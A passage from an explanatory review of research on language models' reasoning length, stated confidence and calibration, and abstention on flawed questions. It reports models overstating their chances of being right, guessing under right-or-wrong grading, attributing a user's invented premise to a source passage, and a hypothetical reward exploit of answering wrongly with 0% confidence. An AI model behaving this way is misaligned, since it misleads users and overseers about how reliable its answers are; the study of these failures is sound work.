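But the model may solve those problems reliably *because* it writes so much. A question can be hard because it needs a lot of work or because an attempt is likely to fail. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes many steps, for example, but a careful person will usually get it right. The length of a model's chain of thought could therefore increase with the work a question needs without increasing with the chance of failure. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) proposes measuring the work needed by the length of the shortest opening part of the chain that is enough for the model to give the correct answer. Text after that point is redundant,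 or harmful if the model goes on to abandon the correct answer.

Lugoloobi and colleagues measured the total length of GPT-OSS-20B's output, so their results don't show how much of that output the model needed. They also plotted length against human difficulty and against success rate separately, so it's unclear how much human difficulty matters among problems with the same success rate.

### Overthinking

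Models write text they don't need. Hu and Wang mention a study by Vankov and colleagues in which GPT-OSS-120B wrote long chains of reasoning even for trivial questions like "2 + 2 = ?". According to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, DeepSeek-R1 writes about 300 more tokens to square a number than to do a sum and then square the result. The second task includes the first, so it should take more work.

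The paper behind that report, *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025), proposes two rules for how a model should spend tokens. If C(x) is the average number of reasoning tokens for question x, C should rise with the complexity of the question, and for two independent questions asked together,

C(x and y) = C(x) + C(y).

R1's behaviour on squares breaks the first rule. A model that breaks both rules could still answer correctly, but the length of its reasoning chains would be a poor guide to how hard a question is.

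Sometimes a model's activations contain the answer while its text still reads like deliberation. In Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, researchers trained probes to read the final answer from the activations of two large open models, one of them a version of DeepSeek-R1, at successive points in the chain of thought. Early in the chains on easier tasks, the text often read like real deliberation even though the probes could already predict the answer. But words such as "Wait" and "Aha" tended to occur in responses where the probes indicated real uncertainty, which is some evidence that they are not just verbal habits. The researchers also used the probes to stop the chain once the answer was clear.

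*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared accuracy across reasoning chains of different lengths. On easy questions, accuracy stayed high at nearly every length, dropping slightly for the longest chains. On the hardest questions, it stayed low. On questions the models sometimes solved, accuracy was highest when a chain was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter. These are also the questions on which the training method used for R1-Zero can change length. The figures don't show that extra text causes mistakes, since a model may write more because an attempt is already going badly.

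### Who sets the effort

If a chatbot takes two seconds to answer one question and two minutes to answer another, the difference may not come from the model. A user or company may have changed a setting, or a separate program may have sent the questions to different models.

Open models such as GPT-OSS, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 have a setting that switches reasoning on or adjusts its level, as *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) describes. In that paper's tests on simulating mechanical systems, reasoning reduced some kinds of error by a factor of three to five, but made one Qwen model write 21 times as many tokens. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that raising GPT-5's effort from minimal to low multiplied the cost by nearly 30, and raising it to medium multiplied it by about 100. Because the change in setting caused this increase,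 it isn't evidence that GPT-5 found the questions harder.

Hu and Wang argue that such a setting limits how much effort a model can spend, and that training determines how the model divides its effort between questions within that limit. In their experiments with GPT-OSS, the setting had little effect on the length of the model's reasoning, and the correlation between length and human response times was nearly the same at every level. But their problems were mostly short. On MATH, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that running GPT-OSS-20B at high effort cost ten times as much as at low effort and raised accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%. On 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, accuracy rose from 40% to 93.3%. So the setting can greatly affect accuracy, at least on problems that need long chains of reasoning.

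When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT had a router, a program that chooses which model will answer. It sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said that the router's choice depended on how complex the request was and whether the user had asked for careful thought, and that it was trained partly on records of users switching models themselves. In such a system, a long wait may mean that the router classified the question as hard, whether or not the model that answered also detected the difficulty.

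With adaptive thinking, the model determines how long to reason on each question. Laurent (2026) reports in *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* that Anthropic is replacing the fixed token budget on its newest models with an adaptive effort setting. The caller still chooses a general level of effort, so the length of the reasoning depends on both the caller and the model. Outsiders can't easily separate their effects, because most commercial models don't show their raw reasoning. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* therefore uses the number of tokens billed as a stand-in for effort.

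Even a model that works longer on harder questions may have learned its judgement of difficulty from another source. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) points out that some training methods use another model to estimate how hard each question is, while others use how often a model solves it. The second kind of training could in principle teach a model to respond to how hard a question is for that model.

In *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026), a model that answers questions about pictures wrote its shortest chains of reasoning on "easy" questions and its longest on "hard" ones. A question was "easy" if both this model and another answered it correctly, and "hard" if both failed. If failed attempts tend to run long, as they did in most of Wang's comparisons, this sorting would produce the same pattern even if the model had not recognised any question as hard in advance.

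### Routing with probes

Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that uses the models' own activations. They had five options, namely two small models and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort. For each option, a probe estimated the chance p of a right answer before the model wrote anything, and the router picked the option with the highest value of

p − λc,

where c is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.1, and a small model with a cost of 0.1 has a 90% chance of success while a large one with a cost of 1 has a 96% chance. The small model scores 0.89 and the large one 0.86, so the router picks the small one. If the chances were 30% and 90%, it would pick the large one.

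On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70% less money. Most of that saving was available without a probe, because using medium effort for every question would have cost $11.78 instead of $40 and given 91.4% accuracy, while the router got 92.1% for $12.56. The probes made more difference on the 2025 AIME, where the router matched the high setting's 93.3% at a reported 37% lower cost and medium effort reached only 83.3%. However, the AIME set has 30 problems, so that gap is only three answers. With perfect predictions of which options would succeed, a router could have reached 95.7% on MATH for $6.44, so the probes' predictions could be much better.

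The router makes practical use of the information about difficulty in the models' activations, but the models don't. The researchers trained the probes, chose λ and wrote the rule that sends a question elsewhere. Without the router, a small model would still answer a question when its activations indicated a 30% chance of success.

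## How well models state their own chances of being right

Few users can train a probe, but anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is. The chatbot may say "90%" about everything, so the figure is of little use until someone has checked, over many questions, how often the chatbot is right when it says 90% and whether it gives lower figures when it is wrong.

### Ways to get a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for the percentage chance that it is right. Researchers can ask before the model attempts a question, so that it predicts its success, or afterwards, so that it judges the answer it wrote. Outsiders can use this method even on commercial models whose developers hide the token probabilities.

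Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a method they call P(True). They gave a model a question and one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and looked up the probability the model assigned to "(A)". Limiting the verdict to two options avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways.

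Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn. Any one of those dates looks like something the model knew, but the disagreement between them shows that it was guessing. Agreement is a poorer guide when a model keeps making the same mistake. In ten attempts at counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", the model always answered 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1.

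Philosophers dispute whether any of these figures is a degree of belief, but researchers can score them like weather forecasts either way.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level q,

P(answer is right | stated confidence is q) = q.

To measure how far a model is from this, researchers sort its N answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate

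calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / N) × |share right − average confidence|.

The result depends partly on how they draw the groups, as *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out.

Discrimination is how well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC measures this, as it did for probes, with 0.5 meaning no better than guessing and 1 meaning perfect separation. If a right answer and a wrong answer have the same confidence, the pair counts as half a correct ranking.

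Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives every answer a 60% chance of being right. Model B gives each of its right answers a 95% chance and each of its wrong ones 85%.

| | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0.37 | 1 | 0.29 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated because it gives each answer a 60% chance of being right and 60% of them are right, but its figures don't show which four are wrong. Model B separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, giving the right ones 95% and the wrong ones 85%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.37, nearly all of it from the wrong answers.

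The Brier score combines both qualities in one number, and lower is better. If q is the model's stated chance of being right, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the average of (q − c)². Model A scores slightly better, but most people would rather have model B, because anyone who had seen its record could learn to trust "95%" and ignore "85%". Relabelling model A's figures would not make them useful for choosing between answers.

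Comparisons between models need care because calibration depends partly on how hard the test is. A model that always says 90% is 40 points overconfident on a test where it gets half the questions right, and perfectly calibrated on one where it gets 90% right. Discrimination can also vary with how good a model is at the task. Psychologists correct for this by dividing a measure of how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy by a measure of how well they do the task. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to apply similar methods to language models.

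### The results from 2022

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with 800 million to 52 billion weights, nearly all of which had no further training after pretraining. The largest model assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options in multiple-choice questions. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

Calibration depended heavily on the question format, though. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The model was much better at comparing answers than at recognising that all of them were wrong.

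Models were also worse at judging their own answers than answers from other sources, presumably because a model tends to write answers that it also rates as plausible. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. It improved with examples, and improved again when the model was shown five of its own attempts before judging one of them, though this helped less with long answers such as computer programs. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right considerably more often than answers in general, and the difference was greater for larger models.

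These results came from models without the post-training that chatbots go through. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research on chatbots has consistently found overconfidence. It also cites evidence that a chatbot's stated percentage is often better calibrated than its token probabilities. In some experiments, however, models' stated judgements of difficulty were close to chance, while a probe on the same model's activations did much better.

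### Predicting success on programming tasks

A model's prediction of whether it will succeed at a task is most useful before it starts, when someone can still give the task to another model or a person. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for such predictions on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They warned the models in the prompt that failing a task after predicting success would be a very costly mistake. They also switched off reasoning, because a model might otherwise solve the task in its chain of thought before predicting whether it would succeed.

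Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Among the Claude models, however, the more capable ones were less overconfident and better at telling the tasks apart, although most of them were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models. The fall in overconfidence is weak evidence by itself that these models judge their chances better, since a model that always gave a 90% chance of success would become less overconfident just by solving more tasks. Solving more tasks wouldn't explain why they also got better at telling the tasks apart.

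In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. If the model accepted a contract, it earned $1 for solving the task and lost $1 for failing. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After each attempt, the researchers told the model whether it had succeeded, and earlier attempts and results stayed in the conversation. The experiment covered all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

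GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and by the fifth contract it accepted only about half. It had rated the solvable tasks somewhat higher than the others from the start, and its profit rose because it applied a stricter cut-off, not because it got better at telling the tasks apart. Its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and every model in the experiment remained overconfident, even after failing repeatedly.

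The models' choices were nevertheless roughly rational given their wrong estimates. Each model mostly accepted contracts above some threshold of stated confidence and declined those below it. From the threshold p at each level of winnings w, Barkan and colleagues worked out how much the model valued money, using the fact that a rational agent at its threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining:

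p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model with no winnings accepts a one-dollar bet only when its stated chance of success is above 70%. If u is the utility of its winnings, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.3. Losing a dollar therefore has about 2.3 times as much weight in this hypothetical model's decisions as winning one. All the real models were risk-averse in this sense.

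The equation produces a u that rises with winnings for any threshold between 0 and 1, so every model's u was bound to rise. Barkan and colleagues also count this rise as a sign of rationality, but the evidence for rationality is that the models kept to their thresholds. The prompt made that easier by asking for the percentage and the decision in the same reply, with the percentage first. It also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which may account for some of their apparent aversion to risk.

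The third experiment tested ten models on 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which require fixing a reported problem in existing software. A model could run up to 70 commands, and after each one it had to state its chance of completing the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

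The Sonnet models quickly became more confident on tasks they went on to solve, which raised their AUROC, a measure of how well confidence separates successes from failures. Their confidence then slowly rose on tasks they went on to fail, and AUROC fell below where it had started. In most of the OpenAI models, AUROC rose throughout. Some of these runs allowed reasoning, but the reasoning models did no better than the others.

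The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. General capability had little to do with the results outside the Claude family, so there is no strong reason to assume that stronger models are well calibrated, though the trend among Claude models is a reason to test them again.

### Asking about effort

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether confidence is the best thing to ask models about. They gave 12 models 38 kinds of task, from chess puzzles to moral judgements. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10, including its confidence, its ability, how pleasant the task had been and how much effort it had required. The models included GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, so the study doesn't cover the strongest models of 2026.

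Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did, while ratings of pleasantness were of little use. On average, the best rating for each model had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence. Part of that gap is luck, because it comes from picking the best of seven ratings for each model. But effort was the best rating so often, and improved predictions that already used confidence so much, that luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

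The claim that effort ratings are also better calibrated is less convincing. A rating such as "this took 7 out of 10 effort" doesn't give a chance of being right, so the researchers reversed the scale and treated the result as a probability. The good match with accuracy may only reflect where on the scale models tend to put their effort ratings.

The ratings were somewhat useful when models gave them in advance and could decline to answer. On the harder tasks, Claude was right 28.2% of the time when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it answered without any instruction to reflect, 35.2% after considering its confidence, and 39.4% after considering the effort required. Gemini's accuracy stayed between 52% and 54% whatever it considered. Its advance ratings gave some indication of which questions it would fail, but they had little effect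 on whether it answered.

### Why models overclaim

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the way the field grades its models rewards guessing. On most tests, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, so a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives some but may still score it below an answer containing made-up facts.

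They propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should say that it doesn't know, while one that is 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points and should answer.

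Right-or-wrong grading is a good explanation of why models guess, but something else must also lead them to overstate their chances of being right. The grade doesn't depend on the percentage a model attaches to its answer, so a model could guess and add "I'm 20% sure" without lowering its score.

Post-training is the most likely cause of poor calibration. Pretraining favours calibrated token probabilities, because the penalty for each prediction is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a token comes next 70% of the time, a model that gives it 90% has an average penalty of about 0.76, compared with 0.61 for one that gives it 70%. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

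Reinforcement learning doesn't use that penalty. It makes rewarded outputs more probable, so a model may give 99% to an answer that is much less likely to be right. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on human ratings also rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. If raters do prefer a confident tone, a model could learn to write "95%" because it earns higher ratings, just as polite writing does.

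The damage that post-training does to calibration may be partly reversible. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human ratings looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 when converting its scores to probabilities largely fixed this on three tests. With only two options, that change turns 99% into about 86% and keeps the options in the same order. Post-training seems to have made that model's probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a change of temperature can't repair.

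### Training models to give honest numbers

If rewards can make models overclaim, other rewards might make them stop. Damani and colleagues at MIT developed a method called RLCR, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where c is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

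p² − (q − p)².

The model scores best on average by stating its true chance of being right, because that minimizes the expected penalty. If its true chance is 60%, it averages 0.36 by saying 60% and 0.20 by saying 100%. The expected reward for correct answers rises with the true chance, so the model still gains by finding better answers.

Some scoring rules that favour honest numbers lack this second property. Suppose the reward were 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus the natural logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would expect 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get 0 by writing an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. This may be a minor danger in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that Damani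 and colleagues also tried rewards with this kind of weakness and found no concrete evidence that models exploited it on practical sets of questions.

The RLCR reward is closely related to the proposal for grading tests. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with a reward for answering only above a given confidence threshold, averages it over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and gets the same formula as RLCR.

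A harder problem is that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence figures the model writes. A model that writes "95%" in every attempt at a question gets no signal that "30%" would have earned a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines this limitation. *ConfTuner* (2025) proposes getting around it by training the model directly on the probabilities it gives to different confidence figures, including those it would hardly ever write. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps reinforcement learning but also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

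Calibration on the training questions is of limited use if it disappears on new ones. Kadavath and colleagues measured this with a different kind of training. They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained it, with an extra output added to the network, to predict its share of right answers from the question alone. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know". They then tested the 52-billion-weight model on other subjects, and compared it with a version that had trained on four kinds of question:

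| Test questions | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Trained on trivia: Brier | Trained on four kinds: AUROC | Trained on four kinds: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

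Discrimination partly carried over to new subjects, but calibration often did not. On arithmetic, the version trained on trivia ranked the questions almost as well as the other version, but its Brier score (lower is better) was more than four times as high. On stories, it gave low figures to everything and had a Brier score of 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%.

The word problems are the best test of transfer because neither version of the model had trained on them. Training on more varied questions raised AUROC on these problems from 0.62 to 0.75, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. These results come from one family of models in 2022, and the newer methods instead train the model to state a number in its answer. Still, a developer who checked calibration only on the training subjects would have been badly misled about the others.

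### Self-knowledge or a forecast

A model doesn't need self-knowledge to accurately estimate its chances of being right. A chatbot might have learned that models tend to fail at long multiplications and obscure birthdays, and it might base its estimate on the type of question, much as an insurer predicts accidents without knowing the individual driver.

Some results that look like self-knowledge fit this explanation. In the contract experiment, either all the original models had solved a task or all had failed it, so a model could have done well by judging how hard a task was for language models in general. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Its P(IK), the estimated probability that it knew the answer, rose from 18% to 78% when they put an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. P(IK) therefore doesn't depend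 only on the type of question, but anyone who saw the article would also have raised their estimate of the model's chances.

To separate the two explanations, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models with the same design on different text, then looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right, by about 6 points on average (46% against 41% for one, 48% against 41% for the other). General difficulty can't easily explain this, since each model's higher figures were on different questions. But the difference is small, so most of what P(IK) measured was probably common to both models.

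Researchers trained two models, A and B, to predict both their own results and each other's. A model with special knowledge of itself should predict its own results better than the other model can. Model A did, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.85 for model B. Both models scored 0.86 when predicting model B's results.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that larger models rated their effort lower than smaller ones did on the same tasks, so the ratings can't depend on the task alone. The ratings still predicted failure after the researchers controlled for text length and for difficulty ratings from an outside source. However, larger models might just tend to give lower ratings, and difficulty for people in general is not the same as difficulty for models. The researchers take no position on whether the ratings involve real introspection.

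Rewarding calibration can't guarantee that a model assesses its chances on each particular question, for the same reason that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honest reports. A model that forecasts only from the type of question will say 90% if it gets similar questions right 90% of the time, even if it usually fails the one being asked. If such questions are rare, it could make this mistake regularly with little effect on its overall calibration.

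## Whether models notice questions that have no proper answer

A stated chance of being right makes sense only if some answer could be right. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) gives the example "Which year did Albert Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?", which has no right answer because Einstein's prize was for physics. A chatbot that replies "1921, but I'm only 30% sure" has mistaken a defective question for a hard one. More knowledge can make a hard question easier, but it can't make this one answerable. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a defect in a question is the same for every model, whereas ignorance varies between models.

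### Four kinds of defect

Some questions lack information. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, give the problem of computing

[(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)],

where the text says only that ⊗ combines two nonzero numbers. The answer is 0 if ⊗ means multiplication and −4/3 if it means division. A good reply says that the rule for ⊗ is missing and asks for it.

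Other questions assume something false, like the one about Einstein. A good reply corrects the mistake and, if possible, answers the question the user probably meant, in this case by giving the year of the physics prize.

A question can also contradict itself. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, describe a classifier with an accuracy of 95%, a precision of 90% and a recall of 85% on data that are half positive and half negative. Take 100 positive and 100 negative cases. A recall of 85% means that the classifier finds 85 of the positives. A precision of 90% means that those 85 make up 90% of everything it labels positive, so it raises about 9 false alarms. It is therefore right about 176 times in 200, which is 88% and not 95%. A good reply points out the conflict and asks which figure is wrong. GPT-4, asked for the F1 score,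 which is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

gave 0.874 without comment. That is correct if the precision and recall are correct, but the user needed to hear that one of the three figures can't be.

Finally, some questions make no sense. Ahn and colleagues quote one that starts by asking about the uses of certain folded layers of rock but ends with the words "are called synclines?", as if someone had run two sentences together. GPT-4 answered with a confident paragraph about oil exploration. A good reply would have said that the question was unclear and perhaps suggested what it might mean.

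People often disagree about whether a question is defective. Ahn and colleagues collected 15,808 science questions that at least one of two trained annotators judged to be unanswerable as written, but both judged only 2,610 of them unanswerable. One question was how many swimming pools a giraffe could fill with the water it drinks in ten years. A model answered 0.91 and stated its assumption that a pool holds 200,000 litres. Ahn and colleagues count this as an error, but most users would probably prefer that answer to a request for the size of the pool.

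### Benchmarks for abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets. It covers questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer, as well as questions that depend on outdated information or on taste. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining (declining to answer or saying that a question can't be answered). Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, and worse even in mathematics and science. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning on problems that all have answers never rewards a model for declining.

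The benchmark includes answerable questions so that a model can't score well by declining everything, according to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026). But a model that always declined would still get an F1 score of 0.62 on the 8,220 questions sampled in that paper. Because 44.7% of them are unanswerable, its recall would be 100% and its precision 44.7%. An F1 score for abstention therefore means little without the model's accuracy on the answerable questions. The automatic judge that decides whether a reply counts as abstaining also makes mistakes, and *TIAR* (2026) reports that it agreed with human annotators 82.3% of the time.

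More recent models still have the problem, to very different degrees. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the right answers from multiple-choice tests and counted how often models chose a wrong one instead of declining. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the eleven models, chose a wrong answer on 17% of the questions in a reading test and 54% in a medical one. The Qwen models did so on 90 to 100% of the questions in every test.

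Some models have become much better at objecting to nonsense questions. BullshitBench consists of 100 such questions on subjects such as law and medicine. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every company accepted nonsense questions at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025, but that Anthropic's Claude models began to object to more than 70% of them late that year. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 series did far better than all other providers' models. In May 2026 the benchmark's maintainer, petergpt, updated *BullshitBench v2* to include a GPT-5.5 chat model, which objected clearly to 34 questions and partly to 39.

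BullshitBench has no sensible questions, so it doesn't measure how often Claude objects to them, and a model that objected to everything would get full marks. Three language models grade the replies, one of them Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they agree only about 80% of the time. Still, Claude's lead over other companies' models looks too large for the grading to explain.

### Recognising a flaw and answering anyway

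A model might answer a defective question because it can't detect the defect, or because it can but doesn't act on it. Ahn and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving models 1,000 faulty questions in three ways. They asked for an answer, asked for an answer but invited the model to say if something prevented one, or asked only whether the question had a fault and why. The models recognised the fault this often:

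| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint | Asked about faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The last column probably overstates how well the models recognise faulty questions. Every question in the test was faulty, so a model that called every question faulty would score 100%, and the comparison includes no sound questions to check for this.

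GPT-4's explanations are better evidence, because in some of them it identified the exact fault. In one question, Jake takes 561 club cards from a deck that has 543 of them and then returns 111. GPT-4 pointed out that a standard deck has only 13 clubs when it was asked about faults, but when it was asked to answer the question, it calculated 543 − 561 + 111 and replied "93". Ahn and colleagues compared 646 such pairs of replies. In about 35%, GPT-4 did the arithmetic without checking it against basic facts, and in about 25% it answered a part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest.

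They blame writing one token at a time, which they think merges deciding whether to answer with writing the answer. But Claude also writes one token at a time and objects to most nonsense questions. The models in this experiment are several generations old, and differences in training seem a better explanation.

Reasoning models have more opportunity to notice a fault in a question before answering. Liu and colleagues tested five open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on mathematics problems made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact. The prompt forbade extra assumptions and told the models to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The best model, Qwen3-14B, wrote this for 54% of the unsolvable problems. The worst, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, wrote it for 17%. For another 28%, the Llama model made up what it needed and gave an answer.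 For the remaining 55%, it reached its token limit without answering, often after repeatedly returning to the same difficulty.

The researchers then interrupted the failed chains of thought and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the chains that had run out of tokens, the model could correctly write "I don't know" when interrupted. When asked at the same points why the problem was unsolvable, the models often gave the right reason. But that question reveals that the problem has a flaw, so a right reason shows only that the model can find the flaw once told there is one.

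Liu and colleagues also trained probes to tell solvable from unsolvable problems. The probes' accuracy rose during the chain of thought and mostly exceeded 80% by the end. But by then the model may have written "the problem lacks sufficient information", and the probes may just be detecting those words.

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) avoided this difficulty by reading the activations before the model wrote anything. They gave two open models a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. As in the study of trivia questions, they found a direction from the difference in average activations, here between answerable and unanswerable questions. With Llama 3 8B, this direction identified 80% of the unanswerable questions in one dataset. The model declined only 57% of them, even though the prompt invited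 it to, so its activations evidently contained some information that its answers didn't reflect.

The direction also affects the models' behaviour. When Lavi and colleagues added enough of it to the activations, the models declined about 96% of the time, and when they removed it, the models tended to answer even when the passage didn't help. However, they had picked this direction from many candidates because it most increased the probability of "un", the start of "unanswerable", the word the prompt told the models to use. The direction may therefore represent a tendency to write that word as well as the defect in the question. It is not just a response to one dataset's wording, because it carried over to other datasets much better than an ordinary probe, and also to questions that are unanswerable because scientists disagree or because they are matters of taste.

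### Premises a model can use

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) gives a model a passage about the Normans and asks how many settlements they controlled. The model replies that the passage doesn't give the number. When asked about the same passage, "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants, what is the total?", it answers 4,800, the product of the two numbers in the question.

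Madiraju tested whether the numbers make the difference, using school word problems from GSM8K and four models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Each problem had an added premise that nothing else in the problem supported. In one, the question "what is the total in dollars?" followed either "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" or "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3". With the first premise, the model replied that the problem gave no financial information. With the second, it calculated 14 × 3 and answered 42.

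Across 150 problems in each condition, models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to say that the question couldn't be answered when the premise was usable. For the smallest Gemma model, the rate fell from 85% to 55% when the premise concerned someone in the problem. For the largest, with 26 billion weights, it fell from 91% to 79%. The gap was smaller in the larger model of each family, but it never disappeared.

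Madiraju calls the premises unsupported, not false, and acknowledges that going along with them may be sound conditional reasoning: if Jones sells each item for $3, the total is $42. Nobody told the models to reject premises that appeared only in the question, and accepting what someone stipulates is cooperative in ordinary conversation. The result is therefore much weaker evidence of a failure, because the added price makes the question answerable. It does show that a model that objects to missing information can still accept an invented fact that supplies it. That matters when the fact comes from a faulty search result or another program rather than from a user who is entitled to assume it.

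Two of Madiraju's other observations are harder to explain as conditional reasoning. Models sometimes wrote "The passage states" before an invented figure, which attributes the user's premise to the source. When Madiraju changed a number late in the smallest Gemma model's chain of thought, the model reached the right answer only 35% of the time, compared with 98% when the number was deleted. The model could have checked the altered number against the problem, but it flagged such errors only 34% of the time.

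### Users who assume something false

Users often mention a false belief in passing. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into questions at five levels of strength. For a false claim such as "vitamin C cures colds" (an invented example), the mildest question would ask whether vitamin C cures colds, and the strongest would demand a report with citations proving that it does.

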